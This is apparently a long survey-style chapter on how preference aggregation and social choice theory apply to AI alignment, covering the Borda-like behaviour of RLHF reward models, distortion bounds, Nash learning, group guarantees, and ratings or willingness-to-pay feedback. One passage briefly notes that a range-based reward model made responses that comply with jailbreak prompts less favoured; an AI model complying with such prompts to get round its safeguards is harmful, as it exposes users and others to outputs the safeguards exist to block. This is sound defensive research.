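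Undecided answers help narrow down a trade-off. If someone cannot choose between a patient who would gain ten extra years and an otherwise identical patient with a child to support, ten years and one child matter about equally to them. A firm choice would show only which matters more. Letting people report indecision therefore adds some cardinal information to a ranking, and is a step towards asking whether each preference is strong or weak.

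These results come from simulated people who report their indecision honestly. Real people might choose "undecided" to avoid thinking about a hard question. The software also picked each question to be as informative as possible, so the benefit could be smaller in a survey with random questions. Forced answers did better when indecision was extremely common, but only on the unlikely assumption that people still answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

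### Values that no single choice reveals

Even a person who is never undecided may care about something that these questions cannot capture. Flanigan and Si illustrate this with two recipients and two equally useful goods. Suppose an agent must give out two food parcels, one today and one tomorrow, and Ann and Ben both need food. A judge cares mainly that neither goes without, so today's parcel should go to whoever won't get tomorrow's. A question about today's parcel alone doesn't specify who that is, and the two possibilities balance exactly, so equality gives the judge no reason to name either person. The same is true of a question about tomorrow's parcel.

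Now suppose Ann is the judge's cousin, and the judge gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1.

| How the agent gives out the parcels | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to Ann | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equality has no effect on either answer, so the judge decides by family and tends to pick Ann both times. Software that considers each question separately puts all the weight on family and gives Ann both parcels, although the judge thinks this is far worse than giving each person one. More answers would not help, because Flanigan and Si prove that varying the judge's weight on equality from 0 to just below 1 changes only how consistent the answers are.

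Even when a value affects the judge's answers, the software can still get the division wrong. Suppose the judge wants 55% of the parcels to go to Ann and 45% to Ben, and measures a division's badness by summing the squared differences from those shares. Giving Ann today's parcel lowers that sum by 0.6 if tomorrow's goes to Ben, while giving it to Ben lowers the sum by 0.4 if tomorrow's goes to Ann. The judge therefore leans towards Ann on both questions, and the software again gives her everything.

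Equal treatment raises the same difficulty. It requires corresponding outcomes in two cases that differ only in, say, a patient's ethnicity, so whether one decision complies depends on what the agent does in the other case. Someone could answer hundreds of questions about individual patients without revealing that they favour equal treatment.

The proof assumes that the judge considers every way of handling the other cases and treats them symmetrically. Real judges may think of current practice instead. If they believe Ben has been neglected, they will pick Ben, and the software may keep favouring people like him after the neglect has ended. A designer can reduce the problem by including the history in the question, as Lee and colleagues did when they listed the time since each organisation's last donation. The designer could also ask people to compare complete allocations, such as both parcels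 for Ann against one each, but this is impractical when a rule covers thousands of cases.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, translating each priority into a formula, and then using comparisons to estimate how much weight each one carries. They have not yet tested this with real participants, and a poor translation could misrepresent what someone meant. In the parcel example, questions about one parcel at a time would still not reveal how much equality matters, so researchers would have to ask about it another way.

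### Moral decisions left to the designer

Noothigattu and colleagues defend combining people's opinions on the grounds that even ethicists cannot agree on the correct principles. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, answer that this moves the moral decisions elsewhere. Someone still has to decide whose judgements count, how to collect them and which rule combines them. Respondents also have to weigh values against each other, and a survey that records only their final choices does not show how they did it.

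The food charity's clients had no vote, and the kidney study relied on online workers who might never need a transplant. These limits on who was asked do not make polling worse than letting engineers choose the weights, and combining many opinions may cancel out individual mistakes. But a designer who removes age from the features, or replaces averaged weights with the Borda rule, makes a moral decision that the respondents' answers do not settle.

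## Training language models on pairwise choices

Developers train chatbots on pairwise comparisons like those in the kidney and Moral Machine studies. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. The Bradley–Terry formula uses these scores to predict the choices. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

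Giving each response a single score makes sense if people agree about what a good response is and their choices differ only through occasional mistakes. If they disagree, combining their choices into one score means resolving the disagreement somehow. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore argues that every training method of this kind implicitly defines a collective decision rule, even if its developers think of it as statistics.

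### Why reward scores follow the Borda rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, for RLHF, this rule is close to the Borda rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short version of the proof and traces the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

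For a given prompt, if developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool, a response's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins against a random response from that pool.

1. Any set of reward scores predicts how often each response beats each other response, and so predicts its average win rate against the pool.
2. If a response wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit. If it wins less often, lowering the score does. At the best fit, every response's predicted win rate therefore equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
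3. The predicted win rate of a response with score *t* is the average of 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*t* − *r*))) over the scores *r* in the pool. This is the same function for every response, and it always increases with *t*.
4. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward score, and vice versa.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give each response any score regardless of the others' scores, and a finite best fit. No finite best fit exists if one response wins every comparison, but a small penalty on large scores solves that problem. The proof does not assume that people agree or that anyone chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

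The last stage of training keeps the Borda order but can greatly enlarge the gaps. RLHF multiplies each response's original probability by *e*^(*ks*), where *s* is the response's score and *k* is larger when the penalty for changing the model is weaker, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1. When the model produces one of the two, it produces the higher-scoring one 52% of the time if *k* = 1 and more than 99% of the time if *k* = 50.

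### Broad approval and urgent need

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the ethical problem using the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company that runs it asks users which responses they prefer, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly harms those who need the grant to afford college.

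For example, suppose 80% of users would gain 0.1 units of utility from seeing other content and 20% would lose 0.8. Average utility would fall by 0.08, but the other content would win 80% of the comparisons and get the higher score. This is the same error that majority voting produces in the first bus case, and collecting more comparisons from the same users would not correct it.

With more than two responses, the Borda rule does not always pick the majority's first choice. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red, although three of the five people like blue best. The other two rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last.

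Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. That can be useful when the majority's favourite would seriously offend or harm other people, but it can also favour bland responses over distinctive ones. Red would also win whether the two people who rank blue last find it unbearable or only slightly dull.

Many developers unintentionally change the rule by asking several people about each pair and keeping only the majority's answer. Fitting reward scores to these labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the colour example, blue wins both of its contests and so gets the highest score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF follows majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison.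 There are then no split votes to average, but that evaluator may not share the majority's view, so the labels and the rewards fitted to them may be unrepresentative.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping some record of disagreement by using a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this model on data in which some raters had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without labels showing which standard was used. The model gave wide ranges where the two standards conflicted. Scoring responses by the lower end of their range also made the model much less likely to favor responses that complied with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. For the college chatbot, a wide range could alert developers that users disagree about the grant, though not that the minority has more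 at stake.

### When paraphrases count as extra votes

The Borda rule's sensitivity to near-duplicates is a bigger problem for language models than for elections, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose a student asks how to pay for college, and the pool contains one response each about loans, scholarships and part-time work. Of the people asked, 60% prefer loans to scholarships and 65% prefer scholarships to work, and they split evenly between loans and work. The table shows what happens if developers add a paraphrase of the response about work.

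| | Average win rate against the other responses | After adding the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 55% | 53% |
| Scholarships | 52.5% | 57% |
| Part-time work | 42.5% | 45% |

Scholarships now score highest because they do well against work, and the paraphrase makes that comparison count twice. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the new response contains no new advice. The number of paraphrases in a pool depends largely on how the model writes and how developers filter its output, neither of which is evidence of what people want.

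Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who also co-wrote the survey, developed a remedy that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool, so two paraphrases roughly split the weight that one would have had. Adding a close enough paraphrase therefore hardly changes the scores. Someone still has to decide how to measure closeness. Software may rate two responses as very similar when they differ only in the word "not", and treating them as paraphrases would be a serious mistake in medical advice.

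### What a mixed population's answers hide

RLHF could in principle do better than the college example suggests, because noise in people's answers carries some information about how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues ask how much this helps. In the model described earlier, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow a Bradley–Terry curve, where a higher *β* means more reliable choices. Developers see the choices but not the utilities, and may get only one comparison from each user.

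If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the difference in utility, averaging everyone's choices would reveal the average difference. But the chance rises more slowly as the difference grows, because it cannot exceed 100%. With *β* = 5, a difference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 62%, while a difference ten times as large raises it to 99%, only about four times the increase.

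The next table shows how this can hide a large difference in welfare. Response A is very valuable to a fifth of users, and everyone else slightly prefers B.

| | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 20% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Majority | 80% | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.2 on average | 0.08 on average | 50% |

The vote is a tie, although A's average utility is 2.5 times B's. If their utilities were swapped, the vote would still be a tie, but B would be the better response. The developers could not tell which situation they were in, even from millions of answers.

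With two responses, tossing a coin gives an average of 0.14. But suppose there are 100 responses, and users value the other 99 exactly as they do B. Every comparison is then a tie, so the data look the same whichever response is the valuable one. Any method must give at least one response a probability of 1% or less, and that may be the valuable one. Gölz and colleagues extend this example by making the majority's preference weaker and the number of responses larger. They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below (*β*/2)(1 + *e*^(−*β*))/(1 − *e*^(−*β*)) from one comparison per user. This is about 2.5 when *β* = 5 and close to *β*/2 when *β* is large.

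The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because less noisy choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value for *β* by assuming that a user would choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. That gives a *β* of about 4.6 and a minimum distortion of 2.34, so a developer could guarantee 43% of the achievable average utility, but no more.

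### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One method achieves this minimum without reward scores. It chooses an option at random using a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the options so that no single option or other lottery beats it. If we draw one option from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, people prefer the first at least as often as the second.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery picks A half of the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. This lottery ties with B because A beats B by 20 percentage points, C loses to B by 40, and half of 20 equals a quarter of 40. It also ties with A and C. The Borda rule would pick B, which wins 55% of its comparisons on average, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. In the earlier cycle among Ann, Ben and Cal, the maximal lottery gives each bus route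 a one-third chance.

When one option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. It would therefore choose blue in the colour example, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a strong reason to use it. But it would also leave out the Pell Grant whenever most comparisons went against it. Adding exact copies of a response does not change how the lottery treats the others, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

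Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. Developers train the model against versions of itself, rewarding it for responses that people would prefer to its opponent's. They limit how much training can change the model, and aim for an equilibrium in which no other model within that limit would beat it in more than half of comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery.

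A short proof shows that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. Let X be the Nash-trained model and Y the allowed model with the highest average utility. With *β* = 5, bounding the Bradley–Terry curve with straight lines shows that the share of people preferring X to Y exceeds one half by at most 1.25 times X's average utility minus 0.493 times Y's. X wins at least half of the comparisons against Y, so 1.25 times X's average utility must be at least 0.493 times Y's. Y's average utility is therefore at most 2.53 times X's, and no method can improve on this bound.

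This guarantee holds whichever pairs the developers compare and however closely they keep the model to its original behaviour. But it applies only to an average over users, and the model may meet it by giving different people different answers to the same question. Random variation is harmless when someone asks for a poem, but a patient who asks whether to go to hospital should not get an answer that depends on chance.

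### When RLHF does much worse

If developers don't limit how far the model may change, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then approach *β*, about twice that of Nash learning, and is at most on the order of *β*². Alipour and Goyal give a tighter bound for the Borda rule, exactly twice the minimum distortion.

RLHF can do far worse when developers do limit the change. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three kinds of response. Here it is with *β* = 10:

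| | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | All but 1 in 2,200 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 1 in 2,200 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the original model hardly ever produces C, and the limit on how much training can change the model prevents it from learning to. The real choice is therefore between A and B, and A has about 220 times B's average utility. But the reward scores depend mostly on how A and B do against C. The majority almost always chooses C over either, so its preference for A over B has little effect on the scores. The tiny minority almost always chooses B over C, so B wins 0.05% of its comparisons with C, while A wins 0.035%. B therefore gets the higher score, and RLHF trains the model to produce B.

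The ratio grows exponentially with *β*, but the same construction gives a ratio of only about 3 when *β* = 5. Nash learning avoids the problem because it compares the models that developers could end up with. RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit if developers pair responses in a way that makes some pairings much more common than they would be with independent draws.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF against this result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They limit how large reward scores can become and attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model produces. If the two match, RLHF's distortion is on the order of *β*, which is as good as Nash learning up to a constant factor. If they don't, the distortion grows in proportion to the logarithm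 of the largest ratio between the two sets of probabilities, so they describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who use RLHF should therefore collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, rather than reuse comparisons of another model's output.

### Guarantees for groups of users

A group can fare badly even when the average is high, as low-income students do in the college example. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) shows how to give every group on a list the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The method works because a chatbot with user accounts can respond differently to different people.

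If each user belonged to only one group, developers could simply run Nash learning separately for each group. But a user may be a parent, over 60 and a nurse, and can receive only one response at a time. With ten groups, training separately for every combination of memberships could require 1,024 runs, most with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one lottery and one weight for each group. Each user's response is drawn from a weighted mixture of the lotteries for that user's groups. After each comparison, the software shifts those lotteries towards the response the user chose and away from the other, and gives more weight to groups whose lotteries did better than the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round.

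With enough data, each group's average utility comes within the same factor, about 2.5 when *β* = 5, of what the best single lottery for that group would achieve. The amount of data needed rises slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the limit on change allows it, the distortion for that group approaches 1, so almost no welfare is lost.

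Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and used the ratings themselves only to measure welfare. Across six overlapping groups, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when a coffee was chosen at random. Nash learning therefore left the worst-off group with less welfare than random choice did, even though it raised average welfare. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The corresponding figures were 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

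The college chatbot could use this method to tell low-income students about the Pell Grant and show other users something else. But developers would have to define the income groups in advance and know which group each user belongs to, and many users would rather not disclose their income. The method can let Ann and Cal each get their own coffee, but it cannot resolve a conflict over a shared outcome, such as which route the evening bus takes.

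### Ratings, rubrics and written principles

RLHF can also use other kinds of feedback, which Halpern and colleagues say include numerical ratings, critiques and demonstrations. Ratings provide cardinal information directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to people's utilities by least squares gives each response a score equal to its average utility. If the students in the college example reported their gains and losses accurately on a common scale, the information about the grant would get the higher score. But a common scale is difficult to achieve, because two students who gain equally may give different ratings, such as 7 and 9 out of 10.

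A rubric scores responses without asking users for numbers. A person or a model gives a response points for meeting listed criteria, such as accuracy or warning of a danger, and the total becomes the reward. These points are cardinal because they set how much accuracy is worth a given amount of brevity. But they measure the quality of a response as the rubric's author sees it, not how much each user gains. Like the points for lung transplants, they put numbers on trade-offs between values without assigning a utility to any individual.

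Written principles need not involve numbers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model, rather than a human rater, judges which of two responses better follows a principle such as avoiding harm, and developers train a reward model on these pairwise comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that the set of principles is also a product of aggregation, and that someone must still use discretion when principles conflict. Principles that rank avoiding harm above helpfulness, without specifying by how much, leave open whether to accept a very small risk of harm for a large benefit.

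### One model for every prompt

Most of these results come from analyzing one prompt at a time. Gölz and colleagues assume that a model can learn the best mix of responses to each prompt without affecting its responses to any other. In practice, a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and the reward model must also predict scores for responses and users that are not in the comparison data.

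Fitting a reward model to pairwise choices can violate even the Pareto principle, which the Borda rule always satisfies. Ge and colleagues, whose result Halpern and colleagues summarise, study reward models that score a response by adding up weighted features. They construct cases in which everyone prefers one response to another but the fitted model gives the other a higher score. The weights that best fit all the comparisons can still rank a particular pair wrongly, because correcting that pair would worsen the fit on others. Later work found the same failure in more flexible reward models.

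Sharing one model across prompts also means trading some prompts off against others. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF balances effects on welfare only on average across the sources of its training data. Suppose a quarter of the data concerns medicine and the rest concerns cooking. If slightly more weight on medicine would raise total welfare by 3 units and slightly more on cooking would lower it by 1, the effects cancel out on average, because a quarter of 3 equals three quarters of 1. RLHF can settle at that point, although moving weight from cooking to medicine would make people better off. To find the better balance, developers would need to know how much each kind of question matters to the people affected, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proved that ordinal data cannot reveal this.

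## Asking for strength of preference as well as order

A designer can ask people to compare options and add a little information about how strongly they feel, which gives more than a bare ranking without requiring a full set of utilities. The table lists six ways to ask, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Request | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A second comparison from the same person | Which preferences go together, and so how divided people are | Someone can link the two answers |
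| A strong or weak mark | Whether a gap in utility exceeds a certain size | "Strong" means the same to everyone |
| An approval line | Which options are good enough | People can tell which side of the line an option is on |
| A few numerical questions | The gaps that matter most to the decision | People answer accurately and on a shared scale |
| Stated willingness to pay | The size of each improvement in money | Money is worth the same to everyone |
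| Full ratings | A number for every option | People use the scale in the same way |

### A second question for the same person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study how much a designer can learn from a large population when each person answers only one or two questions. In their model, every option has numerical features, each person has a weight for each feature, and a person's utility for an option is the weighted sum of its features. They scale each person's weights so that the squared weights add up to 1.

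They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. Suppose software asks random questions that cover every possible combination of differences between two options. For each answer, it records how the chosen option's features differ from the rejected one's. If one person answered all the questions, the average of these differences would point in the direction of that person's weight vector, because everything else would cancel out. Since everyone's weight vector has the same length, averaging the differences from many people who each answer one question gives the population's average weights, up to a known constant.

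But inequality cannot be detected from one comparison per person. Suppose two towns are each planning a bus that can run north or south, and early or late. In Ashby, half the people strongly want the northern route, the other half strongly want the southern one, and nobody cares about the time. In Barton, half strongly want an early bus, the other half strongly want a late one, and nobody cares about the route.

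| | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Choose early north over late south | 50% | 50% |
| Choose late north over early south | 50% | 50% |
| Choose north both times | 50% | 0% |

Moving the bus from south to north leaves average utility unchanged in both towns. In Ashby it makes half the people much better off and the other half much worse off, while in Barton it affects nobody. If people with no preference split evenly, every possible question divides both towns in half, so one answer per person cannot distinguish indifference from strong opposing preferences. Two answers from the same person can distinguish them, because people in Ashby stick to a route, while people in Barton switch routes to keep their preferred time.

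A graded comparison needs only one question. If we ask people whether they strongly prefer north to south at the same time of day, half of Ashby says yes and nobody in Barton does. Ge and colleagues prove that either two comparisons or one graded comparison per person can reveal the whole distribution of weights. A designer could then avoid options that leave people very unequal, or choose a set of options that gives most people something they like. With two comparisons, the number of people needed to estimate inequality grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Estimating finer details may require far more people, and nobody yet knows how many people graded comparisons require.

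### Why other results are less hopeful

Earlier work found that ordinary comparisons can fail to reveal even the average preference, and Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) say in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous choices alone cannot identify it. Ge and colleagues attribute the discouraging results for their kind of model to a fixed set of voters and comparisons. They instead assume that the designer can keep sampling new people and ask about any combination of features.

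In the college chatbot example, the result depends on which questions people are asked. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant but care mainly about length, and half of them prefer short responses while the other half prefer long ones. The other 20% care only about whether the grant is mentioned, and want it to be. If two responses differ only in whether they mention the grant, the one that does gets 20% of the votes. If they also differ greatly in length, the majority splits evenly by length, and the response that mentions the grant gets 40% plus 20%, or 60%. Questions that vary both features therefore show how strongly people feel about the grant, because people have to weigh it against length.

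This works only because everyone's weights have the same overall size. If the richer users cared little about any feature of the responses, they would give the same answers, and the method would exaggerate how much they had at stake. Cal, who may have more to lose than others in every decision about transport, would count for no more than anyone else. Giving everyone's weights the same overall size is a convention for comparing people, like setting everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0, and it needs the same kind of ethical defence.

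### Strong marks and quick answers

Many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), developers have mostly applied rules of thumb to these labels, such as requiring a larger gap between reward scores when the preference is strong. Its method instead learns from the data how large a gap separates each level of strength from the next. On new data, it predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time, although this is a lenient test if there are only a few levels. The method cannot distinguish someone who marks everything as strong because they have more at stake from someone who just uses the word more freely.

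Response times could provide similar information without an extra question. Echenique and colleagues use a standard psychological model in which a person gathers evidence about two options until it reaches a fixed threshold. Larger differences in utility lead to quicker decisions. In the earlier example of a tied vote, a fifth of users gained 1 from response A and the rest preferred B by 0.1. Under this model, the users who preferred A would answer about 2.5 times as fast on average.

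Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by how long it took, and prove that the result approaches the true average difference in utility even if each person answers only once. On simulated data and real choices between money now and money later, the method did as well as one that was given the threshold in advance, while a method using only choices remained biased no matter how much data it used.

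The main proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If Cal reads slowly or thinks carefully about every question, the method will underestimate the strength of Cal's preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) reduces this problem by comparing signals of strength only where the comparison is locally valid, and suggests that response times may work better when the annotation task is simple.

Some answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common when people compare responses for AI training, and proposes judging the strength of the signal by how consistent a person's attitude is. A designer who can ask a second question could therefore repeat the first. This would help filter out arbitrary answers but reveal less about how divided people are than a new question would.

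### Drawing a line

An approval line separates options that are good enough from those that are not. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) considers lines that the designer sets at particular utilities, assuming that each person's utilities sum to 1. People report only which lines each option reaches, not a ranking.

Suppose there are ten options and three lines, at 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. For each person, the agent scores each option at the highest line it reaches, then picks the option with the highest total score. For utilities above the lowest line, this understates the true value by a factor of at most about 2.7. The agent ignores utilities below 0.05, but the best option has an average utility of at least 0.1 per person, so this removes at most half of that option's total. The distortion is therefore at most twice 2.7, or about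 5.4. The same method guarantees a distortion of at most 8.9 with two lines and 40 with one, just below the minimum of 41 for deterministic rules that use only rankings.

With these lines, people don't have to give exact numbers, but they still have to judge amounts. A resident would have to decide whether one clinic site accounts for at least 5% of the combined value of all ten sites.

Asking people which options they personally find acceptable is easier. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) combines these answers with each person's ranking to decide which options society should rule out. One of its rules requires a minimum share of people to approve an option. Another lets a group block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. The smaller the group, the larger that share must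 be.

With three residents and four bus routes, Cal could block an unacceptable route, X, that Cal ranks last. Cal is one third of the residents, so the rule requires Cal to prefer more than two thirds of the listed routes to X, and Cal prefers three of the four, or 75%. If X and Y were the only routes, Cal could not block X, because Y is only half of the list. Adding two near-copies of Y would give Cal a veto, so a designer has to check for duplicates here too.

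Dong and colleagues tested such rules on five datasets, including evaluations of ethical AI and moral decisions. Rules that could violate one of the researchers' principles in theory also violated it in the data. Letting each person draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable options helps to protect minorities, but it doesn't make people's utilities comparable. Ann may find a ten-minute walk unacceptable while Cal accepts an hour's journey because Cal has never had anything better.

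### A few numerical questions

When the agent needs amounts, it can limit its questions to a few options. In the worst case of the earlier clinic example, the agent picked site A. Site E's total utility was 8.5 times as high because A's supporters were indifferent between all the sites. If the agent asks everyone how much their first choice is worth to them, it will learn to avoid A. If it then chooses B, E's total is only about 2.4 times as high, and a second question about E would reveal that E is best.

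Anshelevich and colleagues report that asking each person one numerical question lowers the worst-case distortion from the order of *m*² to the order of *m*, where *m* is the number of options. About log *m* questions per person lower it to √*m*, and about the square of log *m* per person keep it below a constant. These bounds don't assume that each person's utilities have the same sum, because the answers provide a common scale.

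*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), which began this line of research, uses binary search to choose the questions. For each person, the agent finds the lowest-ranked option that is still worth at least a given fraction of the favourite. With 16 options, this takes one question about the favourite and about four more. The method assumes that people answer every question accurately.

Numerical questions can also help when one person has a serious need and nearly everyone else is indifferent. Caragiannis and Fehrs show that if every option is randomly worth either 0 or 1 to each person, asking each person one question achieves close to the lowest possible average distortion. In the earlier example, asking people whether their first choice was worth anything to them would identify the person in need.

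Asking more questions does not always improve results steadily. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis, 2026) is about matching two groups, such as patients and carers, so that no patient and carer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Suppose patient Ann prefers carer P and patient Ben prefers carer Q, but P prefers Ben and Q prefers Ann. Both ways of pairing them are stable, but one gives the patients their first choices and the other gives the carers theirs. Rankings do not show which group cares more, so a deterministic rule based only on rankings can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best stable matching.

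An agent can limit the distortion to 2 by asking each person one question. It finds the stable matching that is best for patients and the one that is best for carers, then asks each person how much they value their partner in their own group's best matching. It chooses the best matching for the group that reports the higher total. No stable matching can give either group more than its reported total, so the higher total is at least half the combined value of any stable matching. Tossing a coin between the two matchings also achieves a distortion of 2, without any numerical questions.

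To do better than 2 with *n* people in each group, the agent needs at least on the order of log *n* questions per person, even if it can choose each question after seeing earlier answers. If it must fix the questions in advance, it needs on the order of *n*. A designer who cannot ask that many questions may gain little from a second or third.

### What people would pay

Numerical questions need a unit, and money is a familiar one. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse of two chatbot responses with the better one. They asked for amounts because they wanted to learn which prompts matter most, and their impossibility theorem shows that ordinal data cannot reveal this. For example, if one model fixes a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers, ordinal data show only that the second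 model wins on two prompts out of three.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that Bradley–Terry scores cannot measure strength of preference, because fixing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every comparison, even though the second matters far more. Their method fits the difference between two responses' reward scores to the amount a labeller would pay to get one response rather than the other. With enough accurate data, it finds the best available model.

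The labellers made more than 25,000 judgements. They said that giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. On new examples, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the kind of answer used in the test, but it does show that the amounts were more than noise. On a small shared set of examples, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

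In one test, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In a simulation where the true rewards were known, training on amounts achieved a 50% higher average reward.

The results were more mixed when they trained a chatbot on the real judgements.

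| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, when the difference is in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, when the difference is in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts did not make the chatbot right more often overall, but it shifted the successes towards cases people considered important. The percentages varied widely with the strength of the penalty for changing the original model, but training on amounts did at least as well at all three strengths tested.

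Money is a poor measure of need when a decision affects several people. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that it favours the rich, who tend to value each extra pound less. Ann might pay £40 to avoid a short walk, while Cal can afford only £10 for a bus to work. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, a measure of how much the amounts vary. If the standard deviation is £40 for Ann and £5 for Cal, their answers become 1 and 2, and Cal's need counts for more. But this method treats everyone's range of concerns as equally important, so it can understate the needs of someone who has a lot at stake in every decision.

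The theorem doesn't address conflicts between Ann and Cal. Whitfill and Slocum treat the preference in it as the developer's, and say they are not combining different people's preferences. Their labellers judged how valuable a better response was, not how much each affected person would gain. The theorem also applies only to rankings that compare responses to a single prompt. A developer could reveal some of the missing trade-offs without giving any numbers by ranking whole models, or by answering questions that span several prompts, for example whether to fix the medical error or the style of the two other answers.

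### Ratings from strict and lenient assessors

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that ratings contain useful information beyond the order of the items, even if nothing is known about how people use the scale except that they give higher scores to better items. A common objection to ratings is that one person's 7 may be another person's 9, but keeping only the order for that reason discards this information.

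Suppose two nurses assess how urgently Ann and Ben need care, and a coin toss decides which nurse sees which patient. Ben's need is greater. The strict nurse would give Ann 2 and Ben 3, while the lenient nurse would give Ann 7 and Ben 9. Each nurse sees only one patient, so an agent using only their rankings would have to guess. Choosing the patient with the higher score does no better, because it always picks the patient the lenient nurse saw.

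The size of the gap between the scores helps, however. The scores are 9 and 2 when the right patient gets the higher one, and 7 and 3 when the wrong patient does. Across the two possible assignments, each nurse scores both patients once and gives Ben the higher score. Ben's leads over Ann in the two assignments must therefore add up to a positive number, so any misleading gap is smaller than the correct one.

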